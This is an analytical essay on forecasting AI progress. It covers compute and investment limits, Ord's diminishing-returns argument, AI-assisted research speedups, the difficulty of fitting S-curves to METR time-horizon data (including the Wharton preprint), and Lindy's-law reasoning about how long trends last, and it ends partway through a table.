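In October 2011, Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves named a more specific obstacle. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reports their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get that software, they argued, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. They expected progress to slow instead because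 of a "complexity brake", meaning that the structure of the brain becomes harder to understand as we learn more about it, according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen hadn't read the book, but he also made more substantial points. He argued that the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression, so the design of the brain can't be as complicated as its finished wiring. Allen had also remarked that accelerating returns were not a physical law. Kurzweil answered that many scientific laws describe the combined effect of countless unpredictable events. For example, a gas behaves very regularly as a whole, even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

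The comparison with a gas fits a mature industry with thousands of engineers better than a field that depends on a few large breakthroughs. On software, Kurzweil has been closer to right so far. AI has improved enormously even though neuroscientists still don't understand the brain in the detail that Allen and Greaves had in mind. Developers took the third route on Allen's list and trained large networks on data, which made the brain's complexity much less of an obstacle.

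### What it took to keep Moore's law going

A complexity brake could also operate without stopping anything, by making each advance more expensive than the last. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

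"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers working on computer chips by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose by a factor of 18, while the growth in chip density stayed close to 35 per cent a year. Each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s. The paper also reports declining research productivity in farming and medicine.

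Extrapolators can point out that Moore's law held throughout those four decades, so anyone who predicted its end from rising costs would have been wrong for a long time. Sceptics answer that it held because companies kept hiring more researchers. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level and their productivity had fallen in the same way, by 2014 chip density would have been growing by only about 2 per cent a year.

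Chip density doubled about 21 times in those years, while the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore required about 14 per cent more researchers than the last to stay on the two-year schedule. An industry whose sales are growing can afford that for a long time. AI developers have been increasing their inputs much faster.

### What AI progress consumes

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power used to train leading models doubles every six months. It also points out that exponential growth in inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain, although investment had shown no sign of slowing when the post appeared. The table gives approximate recent figures for the main inputs.

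| Input | Recent pace or level | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 4 times as much each year | Any of the next three rows |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $410 billion in 2025; about $725 billion planned for 2026 | Investors, or customers who won't pay enough |
| Chip performance per dollar | 30 to 40 per cent better each year | Physical limits, shortages of manufacturing capacity |
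| Power | About 946 megawatts at the largest AI data centre | Grid connections, turbines, local opposition |
| Public human-written text | About 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) usable for training | Models may use all of it between 2026 and 2032 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About a third of the compute needed each year for the same result | Fewer easy ideas, less compute for experiments |

Tom's Hardware reported the spending plans after the companies' first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised theirs. The planned increase is 77 per cent in one year. At that rate, the four companies would spend more in 2035 than the world's current annual output of $111 trillion. Spending growth must therefore slow within a decade, and probably much sooner, unless AI has made the world economy vastly larger by then.

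The power figure is for xAI's Colossus 2 and comes from Epoch's September 2026 ranking. Epoch has estimated that the power drawn by leading training runs doubles about every year. If the largest site's power demand grew at that rate, it would need about 7.6 gigawatts in 2029, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. In a 2024 study, Epoch thought that single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts would be possible by 2030, and that developers could go further by spreading a training run over several sites. So over the next few years, power seems more likely to delay larger training runs and make them more expensive than to prevent them.

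The estimates for text and algorithms also come from Epoch, and both are rough. A shortage of text matters less than once expected, because reasoning models improve by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. Windows on Theory predicts diminishing returns from more data of the same type, rather than a "data wall". But it says progress could be delayed if models have to learn from scientific experiments or from acting in the physical world, which take time however fast the computer is.

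### A worked example: spending stops rising

The compute in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the compute that a dollar buys. If compute quadruples every year and chips give 1.4 times as much performance per dollar, spending on the largest run must be growing by a factor of

4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.9

each year. That is faster than the growth in the four companies' total capital spending, so the largest runs can't keep this pace for long by taking a bigger share of the total.

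Now suppose that spending on the largest run stays level while chips keep improving. Compute then grows by only 40 per cent a year, and its doubling time is

log 2 / log 1.4 ≈ 2.06 years

or about 25 months instead of six. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, it would be nearly 32 months.

Better algorithms partly offset slower growth in compute. If developers need only a third as much compute each year for the same result, then "effective compute", as Aschenbrenner called it, now grows by a factor of 4 × 3, or 12, a year. If spending stayed level, it would still grow by 1.4 × 3, or 4.2. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so algorithmic progress might slow as well. The last row of the table assumes that it falls from a factor of 3 a year to 1.7.

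| Assumption | Effective compute, growth per year | Its doubling time | Time from a 12-hour horizon to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | 12 times | 3.3 months | 18 months |
| Spending level, algorithms as before | 4.2 times | 5.8 months | 31 months |
| Spending level, algorithms slower | 2.4 times | 9.6 months | 51 months |

The final column takes METR's horizon doubling time of roughly 4.7 months and lengthens it in proportion to the slowdown in effective compute growth. This assumes that the horizon doubles whenever effective compute rises by a fixed factor, and nobody has shown that the relation is so simple. Still, the example suggests an end to rising budgets would delay a horizon of one working month by one to three years, rather than produce a plateau. The delay would be far longer for forecasts that need ten or 20 more doublings.

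The slowdown would probably be gradual. Even if a company spends the same amount on chips every year, its stock grows until the old chips wear out, and it can use a larger share of that stock for a single training run.

### Ord's reasons to expect slowing

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued in a series of essays that developers are getting less and less for their compute. He starts from the scaling laws, which are equations, fitted to experimental results, that relate a model's size and training to how well it predicts text. In an early version, the error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so halving the error takes about a million times (2²⁰) as much compute. Developers could afford such gains only while their budgets were small enough to multiply.

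Ord next considers reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning. The model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. These models also use more compute each time they answer a question. At first, reinforcement learning was such a small part of the cost of training that a developer could increase it tenfold with little effect on the total. Ord observed in 2025 that it had begun to cost about as much as the rest of training, so another tenfold increase would multiply the total cost. He also estimated from OpenAI's published charts that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model only as much as 100 times as much compute when it answers.

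But longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. A company pays for a larger training run once and can spread that cost over all its customers, whereas a model that thinks 100 times longer costs about 100 times as much to use. Part of the rise in METR's chart could therefore come from spending more on each task. Ord has written that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Ord's argument is better than a general reminder that exponentials end, because he names the condition he expects to fail and roughly when. An extrapolator has two good replies. First, halving the error has no fixed practical meaning, and small reductions have repeatedly brought abilities that people will pay for. Second, the price of a given level of ability falls quickly once a model has reached it, by a factor of ten or more a year according to Windows on Theory, so an answer that is too expensive today may be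 cheap in two years. Ord's estimates also describe the methods of 2025, so they don't rule out a more efficient successor, though they do show how much would depend on finding one.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All these limits rest on the assumption that human researchers supply the ideas. If AI can do some of that work, the number of researchers in Bloom's equation could grow as fast as the supply of chips, and each new model would help build the next. Windows on Theory leaves open whether this would produce a singularity, a steeper trend, a one-time boost, or just enough help to sustain the existing exponential. In the last case, the trend would look unchanged because AI's help would offset the growing difficulty of the work.

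The laboratories' striking figures on their progress are all self-reported. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), stated that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the September figures. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

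A share of the work is not a gain in speed. Windows on Theory gives a simplified formula, from a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, for the gain when AI can do only some of the tasks:

gain = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

Here ρ is the fraction of the work that AI can't do, and λ is how many times faster AI makes the rest. Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. With infinitely fast coding it would be 2. Nearly all the researcher's time would then go to choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. A laboratory could accurately report that AI writes almost all of its code even though its research advances less than twice as fast as before.

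People also judge such gains badly. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence of AI's effect today, but it is a good reason to want measurements from outside the companies. METR is outside Anthropic, which makes its finding in November 2026 that progress there had roughly doubled in speed more persuasive. By the formula, very fast AI help with half of the work would produce about that speed-up.

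Ramez Naam is unconvinced that an acceleration has begun. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, from September 2026, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had also risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. A steady rise is hard to interpret, because it could also occur if AI were doing more of the research while the research became harder. But it is evidence against the claim that the feedback is already visible in every measure of progress.

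Naam gave a theoretical reason for doubt long before these models existed. He suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence, or faster. If so, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. But by the same rule, the team couldn't have built the first AI. If we rescale the rule so that the team can build an AI with twice its own ability, the successor has 2.8 times the team's ability and the next has 3.4 times. Each generation is still better than the last, but the gains shrink and ability levels off at four times the team's, so there is no intelligence explosion.

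The result depends on how fast the difficulty rises. For chips, each doubling of density took about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. If AI research were similar, progress would speed up as long as each doubling of AI ability added more than 14 per cent to the effective research effort. If it added less, progress would slow unless companies kept hiring. Nobody has a reliable estimate for AI of how fast the difficulty rises or how much each doubling of ability adds to research effort. The compute needed for experiments could also become the bottleneck, in which case even a laboratory with a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips.

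## Whether data can show when a curve will bend

Sceptics often respond to a rising curve by saying that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. Scott Alexander grants in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that this is "technically true". But it was just as true in 2022, when the best model's time horizon was about 30 seconds, and the horizon has since grown more than a thousandfold. To settle anything about AI, sceptics would need to say when the curve will bend or how high it will go. Fitting an S-curve to the data, the obvious way to estimate either, works much less well than it seems to.

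### Why early data say little about the ceiling

The standard S-curve, the logistic curve, follows the equation

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the quantity, y' is how fast it is growing, k is the growth rate at the start and L is the ceiling. The part in brackets is the damping term. While y is tiny compared with L, the damping term is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. When y reaches half of L, the curve is at its inflection point, and the quantity is growing at only half its original percentage rate. At the ceiling, growth stops.

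Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate:

y'/y = k(1 − y/L)

This is a straight line that falls from k to zero as y rises from zero to L. In principle, a forecaster could plot growth against size, extend the line until growth reaches zero, and read off the ceiling. But all the early points sit at the left-hand end of the line. As y rises from 1 to 5 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate falls from 99 to 95 per cent of k. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the same rise in y would lower the growth rate from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent of k. A rough measurement is enough to find k, but telling those two ceilings apart requires a growth rate accurate to a few per cent. By comparison, METR puts the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161.

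Suppose that time horizons do follow a logistic curve, that they have reached 5 per cent of their ceiling, and that they would double every four months without damping. Then k is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 a month, and the inflection point is

ln(0.95 / 0.05) / 0.173 ≈ 17 months

away. The table compares this curve with a pure exponential that starts from the same place.

| Months from now | Exponential, % of ceiling | Logistic, % of ceiling | Exponential ÷ logistic |
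|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.5 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 20 | 17 | 1.15 |
| 12 | 40 | 30 | 1.35 |
| 17 (inflection) | 95 | 50 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 320 | 77 | 4.2 |

After a year, the exponential and the S-curve differ by about a third. Even at the S-curve's inflection point, the exponential is only 1.9 times higher. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so the true value could be 1.9 times lower or 2.3 times higher. If a single model fell that far below the trend, measurement error could be a reasonable explanation.

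Testing more models helps because some errors cancel out, but others affect every model because METR gives them all the same tasks. It had people complete only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. In its March note, METR suspects that most of its longest tasks are shorter than it assumed. This would inflate the horizons of the best models, perhaps by enough to hide a slowdown. One attempted correction lowered those horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

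An acceleration is just as hard to spot. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which asks how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth, the starting point is a model in which AI speeds up its own development and progress becomes infinite at a finite time

T* = 1 / (εcA₀^ε)

Here A₀ is the present level of AI, cA₀^ε is the present growth rate, and ε measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. The model breaks down at the point where progress becomes infinite, so nobody should read that point as a prediction. With a four-month doubling time and an ε of 0.1, it is 58 months away. After 17 months, the accelerating curve would be only 1.7 times as high as the plain exponential. With data as noisy as METR's, a forecaster would have little chance of knowing whether progress was heading for a plateau or an explosion.

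### Curves that perfect data can't separate

Better measurements would solve part of the problem, but Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that even perfect ones might not be enough. Three exact values determine a logistic curve completely, provided the forecaster already knows that the curve is logistic. In that equation, damping grows in strict proportion to y, and a real process may behave differently. Sandberg and colleagues replace the damping term with

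min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

which stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and then declines to zero. They draw four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The curves coincide perfectly until each approaches its own limit, so an infinite number of exact measurements before the first bend couldn't show which ceiling applied. Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when different settings would produce the same data.

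Early data can easily fail to show a coming bend when latecomers differ from early ones. The first people to buy a new gadget are enthusiasts, and the maker may be unable to judge from their purchases how many other people will want it. Sandberg and colleagues simulate an epidemic in which a tenth of the population differs from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two versions of this epidemic produce the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge widely. In AI, a shortage of electricity could have a similar effect, because it would not show on METR's chart until developers ran into it. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* concludes that forecasters have to work out what kind of damping a process has, even though that damping may be invisible in the early data.

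Fitted S-curves also tend to place the bend too early and the ceiling too low. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues fitted a logistic curve repeatedly as the outbreak progressed. The true inflection point came at about t = 20. Until then, the fitted curve kept placing it near the date of the forecast, so a forecaster who updated the curve every day would have kept saying that the bend was happening about now. Because a logistic curve bends at half its ceiling, the estimated ceiling tended towards twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues find this pattern in failed forecasts of peak oil and of Covid-19. For example, a peer-reviewed paper published in July 2020 forecast a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

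Their simplest remedy is not to forecast from fitted S-curves. They accept that governments and companies still have to make decisions, so they also recommend learning as much as possible about the underlying process. To test how much this helps, they took five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, and they did this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they didn't know k and 1.04 when they did. But the estimates were slightly more spread out when they knew k, so someone with only one set of five points might gain very little.

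Independent evidence of the ceiling helps much more. A disease can't infect more people than there are, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on the length of task that an AI could complete. When no limit is known, Sandberg and colleagues advise treating a ceiling estimated before the bend as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early. They also pass on a suggestion from Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil best known for warning that exponentials level off, to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling.

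A forecaster can also try to predict the bend from its cause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers the same assumption as the earlier example of level spending, that each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor, the horizon does too. If so, the horizon's long-run growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of all the compute used for research and development. People can investigate that compute growth before any slowdown shows on the chart. The assumption may be wrong, but a critic can say what would have to replace it.

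### The Wharton paper

In a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Haosen Ge and Hamsa Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and Osbert Bastani, of the university's computer science department, turned these technical difficulties into a public argument. METR had reported an exponential trend and, according to Ge and colleagues, had dismissed an S-curve because its own fit put the inflection point far in the future. They fitted an S-curve to METR's published horizons and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025.

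They used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They then chose the S-curve with the smallest average squared error in minutes, whereas METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. This choice greatly changes how much each model affects the fit. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10 minutes instead of 5, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 190 minutes instead of 173. Measured in minutes, the error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts more than 11 times as much as the error for GPT-4, although it is only 10 per cent of the correct value. Measured in logarithms, the error for GPT-4 counts about 55 times as much as the other.

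A curve fitted to minutes, rather than to their logarithms, depends almost entirely on the models of 2025. METR's time horizons for those in the sample were 56 minutes in February, 94 in April, 109 in July, 138 in August and 173 in November. On an ordinary chart, these points lie close to a straight line, as they would in the middle of an S-curve. On a logarithmic chart, the same rise is a doubling every five and a half months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend of a doubling every seven months. The supposed slowdown therefore came largely from the choice of scale.

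| Curve | Average squared error (minutes²) |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-component model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-component model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Two-component model with exponentials | 2,875 |

These averages correspond to typical misses of about 5 minutes for the single S-curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential. That difference is small compared with METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone, which ran from 81 to 411 minutes. The S-curve was also the only one of the five curves that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising this error, and it had one more adjustable number than the exponential. They say that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

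Their two-component model is more interesting, because it includes a reason for the bend. It treats a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a bonus for reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each component follows its own S-curve over time, and the reasoning bonus applies only to models trained to reason. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and predicts the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Their view that further growth needs another breakthrough is based on this fit.

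These dates fit the pattern in Sandberg's simulated epidemic. The single S-curve bent five and a half months before the last model in the sample, and the reasoning component bent six and a half months after it. S-curves fitted to truly exponential growth could easily have given similar dates, so the dates are weak evidence of a slowdown.

### What the next models scored

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The Wharton S-curve has its inflection point around June 2025, when METR's values were a little over 100 minutes, so it must level off at roughly three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that. METR published its result for the model on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, and estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, nearly five hours, on the tasks it used then. Opus 4.5 wasn't among the 15 models used to fit the curve.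 The lower end of its confidence interval was 110 minutes, so including it wouldn't have disproved the S-curve, but it would have pulled the fit upwards.

On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR had meanwhile changed its tasks, and GPT-5's horizon was 55 per cent longer on the new tasks than on the old ones. Raising the Wharton ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about five and a half hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. If METR counts only its private tasks, which developers can't have seen in advance, Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still above the ceiling. Only the very bottom of its interval, at 5 hours, is compatible with the S-curve. METR later measured a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which leaves the S-curve with hardly any support.

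The same result was much less useful for telling a slower exponential from a faster one. Projecting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to February 2026 gives about 7 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 15 hours with an 89-day doubling time. Both are inside the 5-to-66-hour interval for Opus 4.6.

### Whether the critics were fair

Alexander gave the Wharton paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who saw S-curves too early, ahead of United Nations birth-rate projections and solar power forecasts. He argues that an exponential doesn't have to bend just when someone analyses it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models on the same day as the paper, "effectively debunking the paper in real time".

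Hammond and Alexander were both right that the S-curve failed, but Hammond exaggerates how quickly it failed. A product launch doesn't measure a time horizon, and METR published its figures after the launch, three days before his essay. Alexander says Ge and colleagues at Wharton predicted a likely path, but they wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" and called continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, because a very different curve fitted the same data.

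Still, they invited the misreading. In the same abstract, they argue that the data don't support exponential growth even in the short term, and their conclusion describes progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is subtitled "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", which is a claim about AI progress rather than about the fragility of forecasts.

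They also proposed judging the dispute by waiting for more data and seeing which model had forecast better. Their S-curve failed that test almost at once, so the criticism was fair in substance. Their broader point still holds, because the exponential's good fit had never ruled out a bend. Their date for the reasoning component hasn't been tested yet. If damping did begin to dominate in June 2026, the worked example suggests the gap could take another half a year or more to become obvious.

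### S-curves on top of S-curves

The Wharton model stacks S-curves, an idea that extrapolators also like. Kurzweil explained the long exponential in computing by new technologies taking over from old ones. Alexander illustrates the idea with the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to jets. The record then stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

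In a simplified version of their model, Ge and colleagues multiply several S-curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced inflection points. They prove that the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last. In between, it keeps growing, but its growth rate drops each time a technology saturates. With three technologies, the rate falls to about two-thirds of its original value after the first inflection point and one-third after the second.

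This theorem assumes that every technology is improving from the start and that no others will join. Under those assumptions, percentage growth can only slow down, but METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024. The fitted version avoids this problem by switching reasoning on when the first reasoning models appear, but its curve then depends heavily on arrivals that nobody could have predicted from the earlier data.

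Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to the idea of two technologies. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and judged each curve by how well it predicted results over the following six months, which is a harder test than fitting past data. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including METR's time horizon. A pair of separate trends described those three best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models, though several accelerating curves did nearly as well. Ge and colleagues were therefore probably right to give reasoning models their own curve. But none of the eight candidates was an S-curve, so the study can't show whether the reasoning trend is about to bend.

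If a trend is made up of stacked S-curves, sceptics can't show that it will bend just by showing that one method is running out. Someone who noticed in late 2024 that base models were improving more slowly could have been right about that and still have forecast overall progress badly. Anyone who fits a curve to overall progress is also likely to mistake the limits of the current method for the limits of the field.

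Extrapolators have a similar problem, because the chart looks much the same just before the last technology levels off as it did before each earlier handover from one technology to the next. In the Wharton account, METR's chart includes only one handover, from larger base models to reasoning. One success is very little evidence of how often a field finds a new method when it needs one.

The next change of pace could also be a speed-up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a path on which progress is exponential while humans do the research, speeds up as AI takes over, settles into a faster exponential when the research cycle can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. Someone who knew that AI progress must end in an S-curve could therefore still fail to predict the speed-up.

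### How far ahead a good fit can be trusted

METR's trend line had an R² of 0.98, but a logistic curve that had reached only 5 per cent of its ceiling would have given almost exactly the same figure. The high R² therefore does not show that the trend will continue, although many readers took it as a sign that it would. One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve is that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but not a reason to believe that the ceiling is far away.

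METR's forecast of AI that can do a month's work has the same limitation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an 80 per cent confidence interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, on the stated condition that the trend continues and the results carry over to real work. The interval covers uncertainty about the slope of the line. A reader who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the trend will bend before then has to lower their confidence in the forecast separately, and they can't use the chart to estimate that chance.

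Confident forecasts of exponential growth and of a plateau therefore share the same weakness when they rest on a fitted curve alone. The size of the error depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. Suppose a forecaster is unknowingly at the inflection point of a logistic curve and extends the original exponential growth from there. After one doubling time, the forecast is 1.5 times too high, an error METR could hardly detect. After three doublings it is 4.5 times too high, and after ten it is more than 500 times too high.

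Some sceptics want forecasters always to draw an S-curve, because growth must eventually end and an exponential never does. The usual reply is that a simple approximation is fine within its range, just as a street map can treat the ground as flat. The sceptics are right to object when a forecaster doesn't say where that range ends, but an S-curve with an invented ceiling doesn't solve the problem, because the ceiling will be wrong. One participant in an online debate about this has bet $250 that AI task lengths will grow much more slowly than an exponential. He says he has a long list of specific reasons, none of which came from fitting an S-curve.

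## How long an unexplained trend should be expected to last

Forecasters need a default assumption about how long a trend will last when a chart can't show where it will end and nobody fully understands its causes. In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on S-curves, Scott Alexander wrote that forecasters know what data centres cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of data, or why the scaling laws work at all. He proposed that anyone who regards AI progress as a complete mystery should fall back on Lindy's law and expect progress to continue for about as long as it already has.

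Most people date the era of scaling from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. Alexander therefore expected it to last "on average, another seven years", with a 22 per cent chance that it would end within two. He concluded that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level needs to explain why.

### Where the 22 per cent comes from

Under this version of Lindy's law, something that has lasted t years will last at least s more with probability

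t / (t + s)

This is a Pareto distribution, in which a trend's chance of reaching a given age is inversely proportional to that age. A trend has a one-in-two chance of reaching twice its present age and a one-in-three chance of reaching three times its present age. A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78 per cent, chance of lasting two more years and a 22 per cent chance of ending sooner.

The median is t, the value of s at which the formula equals one half. The 25th percentile, the point by which a quarter of such trends will have ended, is t/3.

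| Further time | Chance that a seven-year-old trend has ended |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% |
| 2 years | 22% |
| 2 years 4 months | 25% |
| 7 years | 50% |
| 21 years | 75% |
| 63 years | 90% |

The mean remaining lifetime is infinite, because the next s years contribute t × ln(1 + s/t) to it, and this grows without limit as s increases. Alexander's "on average" must therefore refer to the median.

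The distinction changes the forecast. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the law in 1982 after a story about comedians at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen, wrote of the mean. As Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out, the mean and the median can't both equal the present age. For the mean to equal it, the formula has to be squared:

(t / (t + s))²

A seven-year-old trend then has a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is 2.9 years. People who quote Lindy's law rarely say which version they mean.

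### Gott's random moment

Alexander supports the law with the example of a geyser. A passer-by who reads on a sign that it last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, because that would require arriving at an extremely unusual moment. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that he reasoned in the same way when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. The wall was eight years old, and he had no special knowledge of East–West relations. He assumed that he had come at a random moment in the wall's life, so there was a 50 per cent chance that he was seeing it during the middle half. At the start of that half, the wall would have three times its present age still to go, and at the end only a third. He told a friend that it would probably last at least another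 two years and eight months, but no more than another 24 years. The wall came down 20 years after his visit.

Gott (1993) published the argument in *Nature*. If the fraction of a thing's life that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance that this fraction is below t/(t + s) is t/(t + s), which is the Pareto formula again.

Gott tested the method on the 313 heads of state and government in office on the day his paper appeared. He predicted with 95 per cent confidence that each would remain in office for a further 1/39 to 39 times as long as they had already served. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports 295 successes, 17 failures and one case still open. The success rate is impressive, but the intervals are so wide that, for a seven-year-old AI trend, the same method predicts an end between two months and 273 years away.

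The physicist Carlton Caves thought the argument was wrong. He collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department, picked the six older than ten, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered him odds of two to one, but Gott refused. Caves (2008) confirmed in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six had died and that he would have won every bet.

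Gott replied that the rule works for a random dog and that the oldest dogs in a group are "special by definition". Caves agreed that it works for dogs whose ages nobody has looked up, but said that it then predicts nothing about a particular dog. Once the age is known, the chance of surviving longer depends on how long dogs usually live:

share that reach age t + s / share that reach age t

This equals Gott's formula only if the forecaster starts with no idea of a typical lifespan, in which case Caves considers Gott's rule the best available. On his blog Fooled by Randomness, Nassim Taleb, who popularised the Lindy effect, similarly restricts it to things whose lifetimes have no characteristic scale.

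An AI forecaster is in Caves's position, knowing the age of one trend. Alexander's figure therefore depends on the assumption that nobody knows how long such trends last, and the geyser story adds little.

### An unknown risk of stopping

Pierre-Simon Laplace's urn problem gives a better argument for the default, because it doesn't need a random visitor. He imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white, putting each one back. If every mix is equally likely at the start and the first n balls are white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If each year of AI progress counts as a white ball, the chance of a black one within the next two years is 20 per cent, close to Alexander's figure.

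Ord extends this to continuous time. Suppose a trend has the same risk of ending every year, but nobody knows how large that risk is. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the risk is small, so the trend's expected remaining life grows even though the risk itself has not changed.

Sceptics can also dispute how this version assumes the risk of an end changes as a trend ages. If the risk rises in proportion to the trend's age, Ord's calculation leads to the squared formula and a 40 per cent chance of an end within two years. If the risk rises exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears, which Ord suggests is why it doesn't apply to human lifespans. Spending on the largest AI training runs has risen exponentially, and a sceptic could argue that the risk of a halt has risen with it. But higher spending doesn't always bring higher risk, because a company whose revenue grows as fast as its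 spending may be no closer to running out of money.

### Who is looking, and when the clock started

Gott said his method doesn't apply to weddings, because guests are there for the start of the marriage and so can't treat the date as a random moment in it. A commenter on Centauri Dreams (2012) made a similar objection to Gott's forecast for human spaceflight, arguing that people are more likely to ask how far along we are at some stages than at others.

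People argue about AI trends because the trends have become striking. If trends become striking only in the second half of their lives, Gott's reasoning gives a seven-year-old trend a 44 per cent chance of ending within two years, and it can't last more than another seven years. If they become striking only in the first half, it will last at least seven more years. It's hard to say which bias is stronger, since an exponential always looks more dramatic than it ever has before. Kurzweil was already struck in 2001 by the growth of computing, which still had a long way to go.

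The starting date matters more. Alexander describes the median wait as "the amount of time since the last change", and METR's figures suggest that progress sped up in 2024.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, the earliest date Alexander mentions | 9 years | 18% |
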